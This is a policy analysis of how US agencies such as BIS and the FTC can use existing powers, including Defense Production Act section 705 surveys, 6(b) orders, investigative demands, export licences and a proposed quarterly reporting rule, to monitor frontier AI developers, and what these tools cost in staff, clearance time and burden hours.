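# Monitoring frontier AI developers with existing legal powers and a small staff

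## What an agency may ask for, and what asking costs

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. US agencies could use existing powers, most of them older than the industry, to learn what these companies are doing. An agency can send compulsory questionnaires, take testimony under oath, attach conditions to export licences, sign testing agreements, or read reports that companies already file elsewhere. These tools need no new statute and, apparently, no large staff. They differ a good deal in how much an agency sees and how much they slow a developer down.

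An agency needs such tools because a developer knows a great deal that outsiders cannot observe. It knows which training runs are under way and how large they are. It also knows how an unreleased model did in tests for dangerous abilities, who can access the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief would want to copy), and how heavily its own staff already rely on a model that won't be released to the public for months. Outsiders see the product on release day, plus whatever the company chooses to publish with it. Job advertisements, chip purchases and electricity demand give rough clues to the rest, but they don't reveal test results. Developers keep much of this secret for ordinary commercial reasons, since rivals would like the same information.

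President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 gives a fair idea of what information officials thought they lacked. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could pose serious security risks. The reports were to cover training and its security, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. President Trump has since rescinded the order, but the law it relied on remains in force.

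In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024), the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, surveyed the federal government's existing powers to monitor frontier AI, meaning to learn what happens, and to control it, meaning to permit or forbid what happens. The institute considered whether the executive could, without Congress, build a full regime to track and license AI hardware and the training of frontier models, and to license the models' release. It concluded, in short, that the executive could not. But licensing is much the harder part of that regime, and the Defense Production Act, which the institute ranked first among the existing authorities, was already being used at the time to track the training of models.

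The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including powers to monitor companies and to control them. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that Biden's reporting order had relied on Title VII, which lets the government gather information. Hegseth's threat most likely rested on Title I, which lets the president move government orders to the front of the queue and, on a much less tested reading, make a company accept work it does not want. Rozenshtein called the move from Title VII to Title I an enormous escalation.

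A company that receives a government questionnaire may not see a clear line between monitoring and control. It has to assume that officials will remember its answers when they use their other powers. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, to the effect that a power the government merely might use can give it enough leverage. A developer that fears control therefore has a reason to answer narrowly, which could limit what the agency learns from monitoring.

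### The Bureau of Industry and Security

The agency best placed to ask, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department, holds powers of both kinds. It runs export controls on "dual-use" items, which have both military and civilian uses. It keeps the Commerce Control List, more than 3,000 items that need a licence for export to some or all countries, and the Entity List of foreign organisations that face extra restrictions. It administers the regulations for priority orders under Title I of the DPA. It also surveys industries that matter to defence, though according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, it had last assessed the US AI sector in 1994.

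BIS is small for this list of duties. In the mid-2020s it had several hundred employees and a budget of around $200 million a year, and licensing and enforcement take up most of both. It has little room to grow under the law that funds the government until 11 December 2026. That law keeps the Commerce Department at its fiscal 2026 spending rate and forbids agencies to use the money to start any project or activity that had no funding that year (Congressional Record, 2026). This should allow another survey from an office that already does surveys, but probably not a new office for monitoring AI companies.

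Expertise may be harder to get than headcount. The agency needs people who know what to ask a developer and can recognise an evasive answer, and they earn far more in industry. Section 703 of the DPA lets agency heads hire outside the competitive civil service and pay higher salaries. Section 710 allows a reserve of outside experts whom the government can place in executive posts during a defence emergency, but as of 2024 the reserve had no active units and a record of poor funding and management going back to the Cold War. For a survey of fewer than ten companies, two or three good hires under section 703 would provide much of the expertise needed.

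### How section 705 works

Section 705 of the DPA gives the president the power to obtain information. Executive Order 13603 delegates that power to the Commerce Department, where BIS exercises it.

Under section 705, the government may demand only information that the president considers necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. The section expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of "national defense", which now covers a variety of national emergencies, but the purpose requirement still limits what BIS can ask. BIS could easily tie a question about the theft of model weights to defence, but would struggle to do the same for one about a chatbot's political leanings.

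Before the agency asks anything, a competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the agency must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second requirement could limit what BIS asks of AI developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another Commerce Department unit, tests models by agreement with their developers, and a company could fairly object if BIS demanded results that CAISI already held.

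The agency then chooses how to collect the information, which the statute allows it to do "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation creates a standing duty for everyone who fits a description. A subpoena orders a named person or company to produce documents or appear. "Otherwise" leaves room for the industrial base survey, a compulsory questionnaire on the state of an industry that matters to defence, which is how the Commerce Department has most often used the section. Whichever form it picks, the government can require reports, make a company keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, premises and property, which on paper would let an inspector enter a developer's data centre.

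If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further defiance as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, but prison for an individual and contempt for the company are serious threats. Because the DPA carries criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest with even a far more aggressive order under the Act, and to go straight to court for a restraining order.

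Under section 705(d), officials may not publish or disclose information a company hands over if the president deems it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment when submitting it, unless the president finds that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer.

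That is decent protection for most industries, because BIS can survey several hundred manufacturers and publish totals without exposing any one of them. With only five or six respondents, each company can subtract its own figures from the totals and make a good guess at the others'. A survey of frontier developers would therefore have to stay largely unpublished, and Congress and the public would learn little from it directly. A secrecy rule also doesn't prevent theft. A file containing the training plans and security weaknesses of every leading developer would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, so the companies would be right to ask where BIS meant to keep it.

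Politics also limits what an agency can ask for. When Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that peacetime collection of industrial data under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" in business. His remark is not binding, but *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* takes it as a sign that Biden's use of the section was historically unusual, especially because past surveys covered a single point in time and the 2023 order called for reports on an "ongoing basis". The dispute over ongoing reporting came to a head with the quarterly reporting rule proposed in 2024.

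### Whether section 705 is still in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and lately Congress has renewed it for short periods. The 2019 renewal ran to 30 September 2025. The Act then lapsed for more than a month before a law of November 2025 extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Another extension carried it to 30 September 2026. Section 2004 of the current stopgap funding law changes the expiry date in the DPA's sunset clause, section 717(a), to 11 December 2026. The House cleared the measure on 1 September by 370 votes to 48, and the president signed it that week, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

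Section 705 is in force at the start of December 2026, but the sunset clause ends it on 11 December unless Congress acts. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) still listed the funding deadline as open on 3 December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that the White House had suggested a further stopgap to 31 March. Funding the agencies does not extend the DPA, so a stopgap would also need a line amending section 717(a), as the September law had.

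A few provisions of the Act never expire, so news that a president has used it doesn't necessarily show that the rest is still in force. The Congressional Research Service lists four: 50 U.S.C. 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565. The list includes section 708 (4558) but not section 705 (4555). Under section 708 the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies, which then have a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under the agreement. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump turned to the DPA to rebuild munitions stocks that the war with Iran had run down. To the extent that he relied on section 708, this is not evidence that section 705 is still in force, because he could have done the same even if section 705 had lapsed.

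Section 303, which funds industrial capacity, is better evidence because it does expire. The law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarises a use of it for oil production and refining. But neither example is needed, because the text of section 717(a) settles the matter.

If Congress lets the date pass, it could be unclear whether the section 705 power survives. Section 705 grants the power for as long as the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards, but section 717(a) ends all of Title VII, including section 705, apart from the exempt sections. Government lawyers could rely on the two-year clause, and a company that wanted to refuse could rely on the sunset. The clause best fits finishing old business, such as checking compliance with orders issued before the lapse, so it would be a weak basis for a first survey of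 frontier AI.

Section 708 would remain in force in any case. The Institute for Law and AI suggested that developers could use it to share information about dangerous capabilities without fear of antitrust suits, but the sharing would be voluntary.

A longer-term fix is pending. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would renumber the Act's titles, add public health events, among other things, to the definition of national defence, and let more officials collect information, for instance on how executive agencies plan to use the DPA. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 and reported it in April 2026, but in September Congress instead extended the existing expiry date by ten weeks. An agency planning a survey that will take several months has to allow for that date.

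### The Paperwork Reduction Act

Even with section 705 in force, BIS needs clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, before it can send a questionnaire to a whole industry. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires this clearance whenever an agency puts identical questions to ten or more persons, and companies count as persons. The Act also covers voluntary questions, so an agency cannot avoid it by dropping the threat of penalties.

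Clearance normally takes three to four months, not counting drafting. The agency publishes the proposed questions and gives the public 60 days to comment. It then sends them to OMB, which must allow another 30 days for comment and has 60 days in all to decide. Approval lasts at most three years. If the ordinary procedure would risk public harm, the agency can request emergency clearance, which lasts at most 180 days.

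If an agency skips the process and issues a form without a required OMB control number, the government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring the form.

An agency may not be able to avoid OMB review by limiting its questions to nine companies, even though there are few frontier developers. Under OMB's regulations, a reporting duty in a rule of general applicability automatically counts as reaching ten or more persons, however few companies meet its terms at the time. The regulations also presume that ten or more persons are involved when an agency addresses questions to all or a substantial majority of an industry.

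An agency could contest the presumption by trying to show that the industry has only nine members. It could also argue that the industry is AI development as a whole, which has hundreds of companies, so nine are far from a majority. Neither argument is absurd, but both are awkward for an agency that chose its nine companies because they do nearly all the work that concerns it. The count also covers twelve months, so BIS could not stay under the threshold by sending nine forms in March and a few more in June.

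Other routes round the Act are narrower. It exempts investigations of specific companies and intelligence activities, but expressly does not exempt a general investigation of an entire industry, other than an antitrust investigation. An agency may also put different questions to different companies, since the ten-person test concerns identical questions. That works for following up a particular incident but is nearly useless for comparing developers, because comparison depends on everyone answering the same question.

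As part of clearance the agency must estimate burden hours, the time that respondents will spend on their answers. The sum is simple:

total burden hours = number of respondents × responses per year × hours per response

In November 2026, BIS and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on additive manufacturing, the industrial version of 3D printing (Newsroom America). If, for illustration, each company needed ten hours to answer, the total would be 5,000 hours. Nine AI developers could each spend 200 hours on a much more searching questionnaire, for a total of only 1,800 hours.

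Monitoring frontier developers takes few burden hours, but burden hours leave out much of what it imposes on a developer. They count an hour from a compliance officer the same as an hour from one of the few engineers who understand a particular training run. They also leave out postponed releases, damage from leaks, and the time lawyers spend working out what a vague question means. "Regulatory friction" is a better term for everything monitoring imposes on a developer, and burden hours capture only the part that is easiest to count.

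### Export licences and deemed exports

BIS's other main source of leverage is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which does not depend on the DPA and has no expiry date. It lets BIS require a licence before anyone sends a controlled item abroad, and software and data can be items. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, which practitioners call a deemed export. For an AI developer with researchers from many countries, this could be the most disruptive part of the system, because a control on its technology might require licences for its own employees. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, without writing a general rule, by sending what lawyers call an is-informed letter. Anthropic received such letters in June 2026.

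Export licensing is meant to control exports, and any monitoring it provides is a by-product. An applicant has to tell BIS what it wants to send, to whom and for what use, and BIS can make later reports a condition of the licence. But BIS learns only about transactions that need a licence. A developer that trains a model domestically, with staff who need no licence, and uses it only internally may never have to apply. The regulations also generally exclude software that its maker has published without restrictions, so a company that releases a model openly may fall outside them.

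### Five questions for every case

A broad legal power can still be of little practical use to an agency if the power expires, requests must go through a clearance procedure, or too few people can read the answers. Five questions help show how these limits differ between cases.

1. What law does the tool rest on? This includes whether that law is in force, and whether it covers repeated reporting or only a single request.
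2. How many staff does it need? Sending a form takes few people. Checking the answers takes more, and they need to know how developers train and test models.
3. What does it cost the company? Burden hours are a start, but delay to releases, the risk of leaks and legal uncertainty usually matter more.
4. What does the agency learn? A sworn answer about a model still in training is worth more than a description of one already on sale, and an answer that somebody can check is worth more than one that nobody can.
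5. How can it fail? A court may strike the demand down or a company may answer narrowly. The law may lapse halfway through. It is also possible for everyone to comply in full and for the agency to have asked about the wrong thing.

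## One-off compulsory questionnaires from BIS and the Federal Trade Commission

In January 2024, two US agencies required AI companies to answer questions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, announced orders to five companies on 25 January. BIS sent out its own survey the next day. Neither agency needed new legislation, and BIS could give the work to an office that had been running surveys for decades.

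### The BIS survey of January 2024

The BIS survey began with section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. The section instructed the Commerce Department to require reports, so companies had no duty to report until the department acted. The section covered companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or intended to develop one. A separate paragraph covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, who would have to report its location and computing power.

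BIS surveyed AI companies in January 2024, 88 days after Biden's AI order. According to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the rule BIS proposed that September, the survey was mandatory and went to companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" advanced AI models. BIS did not name the companies. When the order came out, Bloomberg Law expected companies like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google to have to report (*Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023), and they are still the obvious guesses.

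In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the order's reporting thresholds, a surprisingly wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. It may have kept the range wide to protect the respondents. It also noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models, so perhaps most recipients of the survey only planned to cross it.

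Since BIS picked the recipients, the survey could only reach companies BIS already knew about. That was probably a small weakness in 2024, because training a frontier model took so much computing power that few companies could do it unnoticed. But BIS could still have missed a new company with rich backers.

BIS's public documents described the questions only by topic, as covering what section 4.2(a) required. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI wrote in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that the information was similar to what BIS later proposed to collect every quarter. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether BIS asked for full red-team results or a summary, or how far ahead a company had to look when it reported planned training. These details greatly affect how useful the answers were, since a company asked only for a summary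 could truthfully reduce a worrying test to one reassuring sentence.

The survey's existence was unclear for months. The White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had started requiring companies to report on the most powerful models, including safety test results. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, written after the proposed rule came out in September, concluded that the White House had apparently meant a mandatory survey.

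BIS treated the companies' answers as a baseline to be updated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) called the survey a pilot when it announced the quarterly rule, under which companies that had answered in full would have reported only additions and changes. FedScoop reported that the pilot had found such information "vital" for making sure that models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried little risk of misuse by adversaries. That finding supports collecting more information but doesn't show what the companies said. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to keep the answers up to date.

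BIS did count the survey as a proper assessment. Its *Supporting Statement* for a 2025 request to OMB lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among five surveys conducted since the previous approval. BIS says it typically delivers a final report within 12 to 18 months of the formal request. On that schedule, a report would have been due between January and July 2025, counting from the day the survey went out. There seems to be no public version, though other officials may have read a confidential one.

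### The standing clearance

BIS almost certainly sent the AI survey under OMB control number 0694-0119, a standing clearance for its industrial base surveys. The 2025 request to renew this clearance lists the AI assessment, and BIS sent the survey in under three months, less time than an ordinary clearance takes.

BIS once needed separate OMB approval for each survey. It now has a single approval for all of them, which it renews every three years, and each new survey counts against an approved total of responses and burden hours. Before its 2022 survey of the microelectronics industry, for example, BIS had 28,000 responses and 308,000 burden hours available, and the survey was to use 1,000 responses and 16,000 hours. OMB still received a description of the survey, but BIS did not have to publish a separate notice and wait for comments.

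This makes the ten-person threshold much less of an obstacle for BIS than for an agency without an existing clearance. BIS already has permission to question thousands of companies, so it doesn't need to argue about whether nine frontier developers make up an industry. But the public loses the chance to comment on each questionnaire. When BIS invited comments on the whole clearance in 2025, it received one, which it considered unrelated to the collection.

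A notice in the Federal Register (2002) put the clearance at 6,000 respondents with four hours of work each, or 24,000 hours a year. The 2025 renewal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, puts it at 28,000 respondents with 11 hours each, or 308,000 hours. Even at 200 hours each, a survey of nine AI developers would take 1,800 hours, less than 1% of that total.

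A developer could still object that BIS had stretched the clearance too far. BIS told OMB that most of these surveys ask about topics such as employment, finances, supply chains and production, and that some add "a few non-standard questions". But nearly all of an AI survey would be questions about stolen weights and red-team results. If a court agreed that the clearance did not cover those questions, BIS could not penalise a company for refusing to answer them. No company is publicly known to have tried this argument in 2024.

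### How BIS normally runs a survey

BIS usually surveys an industry because another department, often Defense, has asked it to. Staff draft a questionnaire and test it on government and university experts and on companies in the industry. Each company surveyed then gets a letter signed by BIS management, with a fact sheet and directions to a spreadsheet form. According to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, the form's cover page typically explains the legal duty to comply and gives the burden estimate and the OMB control number. Companies return certified answers, which BIS staff verify and analyse. Anything BIS publishes contains only aggregated data.

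By 2022 BIS had done nearly 100 of these studies in 30 years. The 1994 assessment of the AI industry was an early one. Bullock describes the typical study as a bounded project that produces a long document about the state of an industry. In 2019 BIS surveyed makers and resellers of information and communications software for the Department of Homeland Security (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement* for that survey). The Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security followed with an assessment of supply chains in the same field in 2022. BIS therefore had experience with software companies before the AI survey, although questions about suppliers and resellers are very different from questions about what a model can do.

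The 2022 microelectronics survey is the best documented recent example. Congress ordered it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. According to its *Supporting Statement*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to question about 1,000 organisations once and expected each to need 16 hours to respond. BIS assigned three full-time employees and spent several months drafting the questions with other agencies and with companies such as Intel and Micron. It estimated the annual cost to the government at about $1.26 million, of which only $385,000 was for salaries and benefits. The largest item was $796,800 for "compliance support", presumably outside help with getting the organisations to answer.

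BIS's estimate for the whole programme is lower than the estimate for that one survey. In 2025 it told OMB that four employees ran up to three assessments at a time, at a cost of $576,876 a year. This figure covers salaries and overhead but not compliance support, so it probably understates what the surveys cost. A survey of nine AI developers should need far less follow-up to get responses, and BIS could spend the savings on staff who can interpret the answers.

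BIS also assumes that an hour of a company's time costs $57.78, the pay of a federal specialist, which is far too low for senior AI researchers. At that rate, 200 hours of a frontier developer's time would cost $11,556.

The newest survey, on 3D printing, was announced on 16 November 2026. It covers capital spending, machine use, supplies of powder and other feedstock, and software, across aerospace, shipbuilding, munitions and other sectors. *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, reports that the Pentagon cited the DPA as its authority. BIS and the Pentagon started this compulsory survey 25 days before the Act's expiry date, so presumably they expect Congress to renew the Act.

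The same article questions how willingly companies will hand over their secrets, because Commerce's leadership has been accused of ignoring the flow of American technology to China. It predicts that they will answer anyway, some with trepidation, because many depend on Pentagon business. A frontier developer with large commercial revenue depends less on the Pentagon but has the same reason to worry about leaks.

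BIS's usual method also doesn't fit frontier AI very well. It relies on drop-down menus and tick boxes and keeps open-ended questions to a minimum, because they take the most time and yield the least. That makes sense for counting machines in 500 factories. With frontier developers, the open-ended answers are likely to be the valuable ones, since BIS would learn very little about what testers found from a ticked box marked "red-teaming completed".

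BIS also assumes in its cost estimate that only 75 percent of companies will respond, even though the surveys are compulsory. That rate is acceptable when there are thousands of respondents, but if two of nine frontier developers failed to answer, one of them could be the company with the most capable model. BIS would have to pursue every missing answer, in court if necessary, which is quite different from its normal work.

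### The FTC's 6(b) studies

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. The commissioners vote on the orders, and companies in recent studies have normally had 45 days to answer. A company that thinks the questions go too far can negotiate with the staff or petition the commission to limit or quash the order. Staff then read the answers and write a report, which the commission must approve before publication. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that the whole process often takes years.

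The FTC voted 3–0 to send the January 2024 orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said it was examining whether the big companies' ties to AI startups gave them undue influence or privileged access (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). The orders concerned three investments worth billions of dollars: Microsoft's in OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic. The FTC asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them, and their effects on competition and on decisions about new products. It also asked what the companies had told other government bodies, including foreign ones, in inquiries on the same topics, which lets one agency find out with little effort what others already know.

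FTC staff published their report in January 2025, about a year after the orders. They warned that the partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for the developers to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that rivals could not get. These findings are useful for understanding who has influence over a frontier developer, but the study was about competition, so an agency worried about dangerous capabilities would have found little in it.

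The second set of orders, from September 2025, covered companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists seven recipients: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they evaluated the safety of chatbots acting as companions. It says it also asked how they enforced their own rules, such as age restrictions, and what they did with personal information from conversations. The safety evaluation questions are closer to what a monitoring agency would want, but they cover only one use of the models.

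On 23 June 2026, more than nine months after the orders, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) still described the report on chatbots as forthcoming. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, told MLex (2026) that he had chosen few companies so that the study would not "last forever". He did not want to publish a report on an industry that had changed shape since the study began.

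The FTC has since criticised one of its own studies for asking the wrong companies. On 28 October 2026 it sent 6(b) orders to nine companies about their use of personal data to set prices and pay. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, the FTC complained that its 2024 study of the subject had examined only "middlemen consultancies" and had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions". That study would have failed even if the recipients had answered every question honestly. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to ask cloud providers about a model's dangerous abilities when the developer has the test results.

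The AI partnership, chatbot and pricing studies had five, seven and nine recipients respectively, all below the ten at which OMB clearance normally becomes necessary, possibly by design. The studies suggest that an agency without a standing clearance can still question most of the frontier developers quickly, though OMB's presumption about questions to most of an industry would remain a risk.

### The FTC investigation of 2026

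The FTC's current probe of AI laboratories uses a different tool. The probe became public on 30 September 2026, when *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency would demand information in the coming weeks. METR is an independent research group that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used to analyse safety incidents involving their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the investigation covered the whole industry.

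On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands. Curi (2026) broke the news the next day in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). A civil investigative demand is a subpoena the FTC uses to find out whether someone has broken the law. It can require documents, written answers and testimony. These demands are therefore not 6(b) orders, and the FTC doesn't have to produce a report at the end. It may sue, settle or close the matter, and the public might not see the documents whichever it does.

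Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), which draws on Axios and other US outlets. The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The request for marketing documents hints at the legal theory, since the FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers. A gap between a developer's advertising and its own incident records could be the basis of a case.

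On 26 October the FTC went on to demand testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported that day in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency did not say which executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but would not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and no date for the testimony.

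The demand came on the same day that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In the filing, the company warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Investors will read such a warning closely, and it probably matters more to the company than the time its staff spend finding documents.

Ferguson has also indicated what he expects to find. He told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that reviews of the logs showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. That view suits an agency that wants to hold companies responsible, but an investigation built around it could pay too little attention to cases in which a developer did lose control of a system. A safety agency would most want to understand those cases.

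### How the two agencies' powers compare

The FTC's power is more durable because the FTC Act has no expiry date, whereas BIS could lose section 705 on 11 December 2026. The FTC can also choose between a study and an investigation, and move from one to the other. When it announced the 2024 orders, it noted that findings from a study can inform its later actions.

BIS's authority fits these questions better than the FTC's. How a company protects its weights from foreign spies and whether a model helps people make weapons are plainly matters of national defence. The FTC would have to tie the same questions to competition or consumers. It could ask whether a company keeps its security promises, for instance. It would have a hard time asking about a model that the company has never sold or advertised, though unreleased models are the ones a government learns least about from public sources.

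Companies also have different reasons to be careful with each agency. A company answering a BIS survey knows that BIS controls exports, but the survey isn't meant to find violations. An FTC investigation is meant to find them, so the company's lawyers will treat every document as possible evidence. They may hand over a great many documents and volunteer nothing. The FTC gets better evidence of what happened in a particular incident, because it can compare internal messages with what executives say under oath. BIS is more likely to get a frank description of a company's plans, provided the company trusts BIS to keep it secret.

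It isn't clear which agency's questionnaire needs fewer staff. BIS planned on three full-time employees for its microelectronics survey. The FTC named two lead staff for its chatbot study, but others will have helped. An investigation probably needs more people, especially lawyers, than a questionnaire with nine respondents, because a 50-page demand can bring in thousands of documents.

### What a single round of answers misses

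Of the recent questionnaires, only the FTC's study of AI partnerships is known to have led to a public report, and that took about a year.

| Questionnaire | Recipients | Sent or announced | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, frontier AI | Not disclosed | January 2024 | No public report known |
| FTC, AI partnerships | 5 | January 2024 | January 2025, after about 12 months |
| FTC, companion chatbots | 7 | September 2025 | Still forthcoming in June 2026, after 9 months |
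| FTC, personalised pricing | 9 | October 2026 | Study has only begun |
| BIS, additive manufacturing | About 500 | November 2026 | Survey has only begun |

A year is acceptable for most industries, because a factory's machines and suppliers don't change much in that time. But frontier developers can train, test and release a model within months. If BIS sends out a questionnaire in January and the companies answer in March, a model that finishes training in April and goes through red-teaming in May will appear in the answers only as a plan, if at all. By the time BIS delivers its report, the company may have released that model and be training its successor.

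BIS's standard form, which usually covers three years of past data and an estimate for the year ahead, would make this worse. Three years of history helps in judging a chip supplier's finances, but for an AI developer it would mostly describe models that nobody uses any more. The year ahead matters most, and the estimate for it would be the least reliable information on the form.

A single questionnaire also fixes the subject in advance. When reports of the agent incidents began in July 2026, the FTC already had a compulsory study open that included OpenAI. But in September 2025 the FTC had asked about companion chatbots, the problem that worried people at the time, and it had not sent the questions to Anthropic. It had to issue new demands in October, about three months after the first reports.

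Some facts about a developer are unlikely to change every few months, such as who owns it, who can open the files that hold the weights, and who may stop a release. A questionnaire could record these quite well. The agency would also learn which companies keep proper records and whom to call when something goes wrong, which is useful even after the test results are out of date. As a first look at the industry, the 2024 survey was a sensible use of a small office's time.

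Repeating the questions would help with the rest. Sending a 200-hour questionnaire to nine developers four times a year would take 7,200 burden hours, a little over 2 percent of what BIS's clearance allows, and Bullock saw nothing in the DPA to prevent continuous surveys. Requiring companies to report incidents as they happen would be faster. According to Infobae, a task force that President Trump created and Ferguson co-chairs has told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. But companies would report only what they recognise as incidents, and regular questions could also bring out a plan or a test result that nobody had thought to report.

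Staff would be harder to find than burden hours. BIS told OMB that four people were running as many as three surveys at once, each of which normally takes more than a year to finish. If answers came in quarterly, the same people would have to read each set, follow up on the unclear parts and decide whether anything needed action before the next set arrived. They would have no time to write a long report, and officials who needed to act on the answers would probably not need one.

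## The quarterly reporting rule proposed in 2024

On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have kept its information about frontier AI up to date by requiring companies to report every quarter. The rule would have added a section to BIS's regulations on industrial base surveys. BIS never put it into force, but the text shows in detail how an agency could monitor frontier developers continuously under section 705.

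### What companies would have had to report

Under the proposal, a company would have to notify BIS if it is carrying out either of two "applicable activities" or plans to do so within six months. One is any training run that uses more than 10^26 operations. The other is acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster above a certain speed. The Federal Register text applies these duties to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and individuals located in the United States. Its definition of "company" includes universities and research centres.

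The definition of who must report includes the foreign branches of US companies but doesn't mention their foreign subsidiaries, which are separate legal entities. A company might therefore have tried to avoid reporting by training a model through a subsidiary abroad. The company would have struggled to keep its US staff out of the work, so this was probably a small gap, and BIS could have closed it by adding a few words.

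Companies send their notices by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notice lists the applicable activities planned for the following six months, so one due on 15 April covers plans up to 15 October. Because companies file every three months and each notice covers six, a training run planned well in advance appears in two notices before it starts. BIS can compare the two and ask about any change.

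The notice itself can be short, because the company gives the details later, in answer to questions from BIS. It has 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS finds the answers incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit them, and this repeats until they are complete. It has seven days to answer any clarifying questions, though it can ask for an extension on those. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) pointed out that a company may face a compulsory demand for the information, prosecution, or both if it fails to notify BIS.

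BIS's questions must cover the four topics in Biden's order: training, model weights, red-teaming, and anything else about the models' safety and reliability or about risks to national security.

The last of the four topics is very broad, and the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. BIS could therefore have asked about a danger that nobody had thought of in 2024, but a company couldn't have known in advance what it would have to disclose. In explaining the rule, BIS mentioned test results on help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and models' ability to copy or spread themselves.

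A company that has filed a notice and then has nothing more to report must confirm on each of the next seven quarterly dates that it has no applicable activities. For example, if its last notice of an activity was due on 15 April 2025, it would send the seventh confirmation on 15 January 2027. These emails take almost no effort, and they let BIS distinguish a company that has stopped its applicable activities from one that has forgotten to file.

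The rule is less clear about what the owner of an existing cluster has to do. The regulation covers acquiring or developing a cluster, which a company does once. In its explanation, however, BIS expected companies to keep filing for as long as they met the reporting requirements, and to send a short notice when nothing had changed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked BIS to state in the rule that a company could simply confirm that a reported model or cluster was still in operation.

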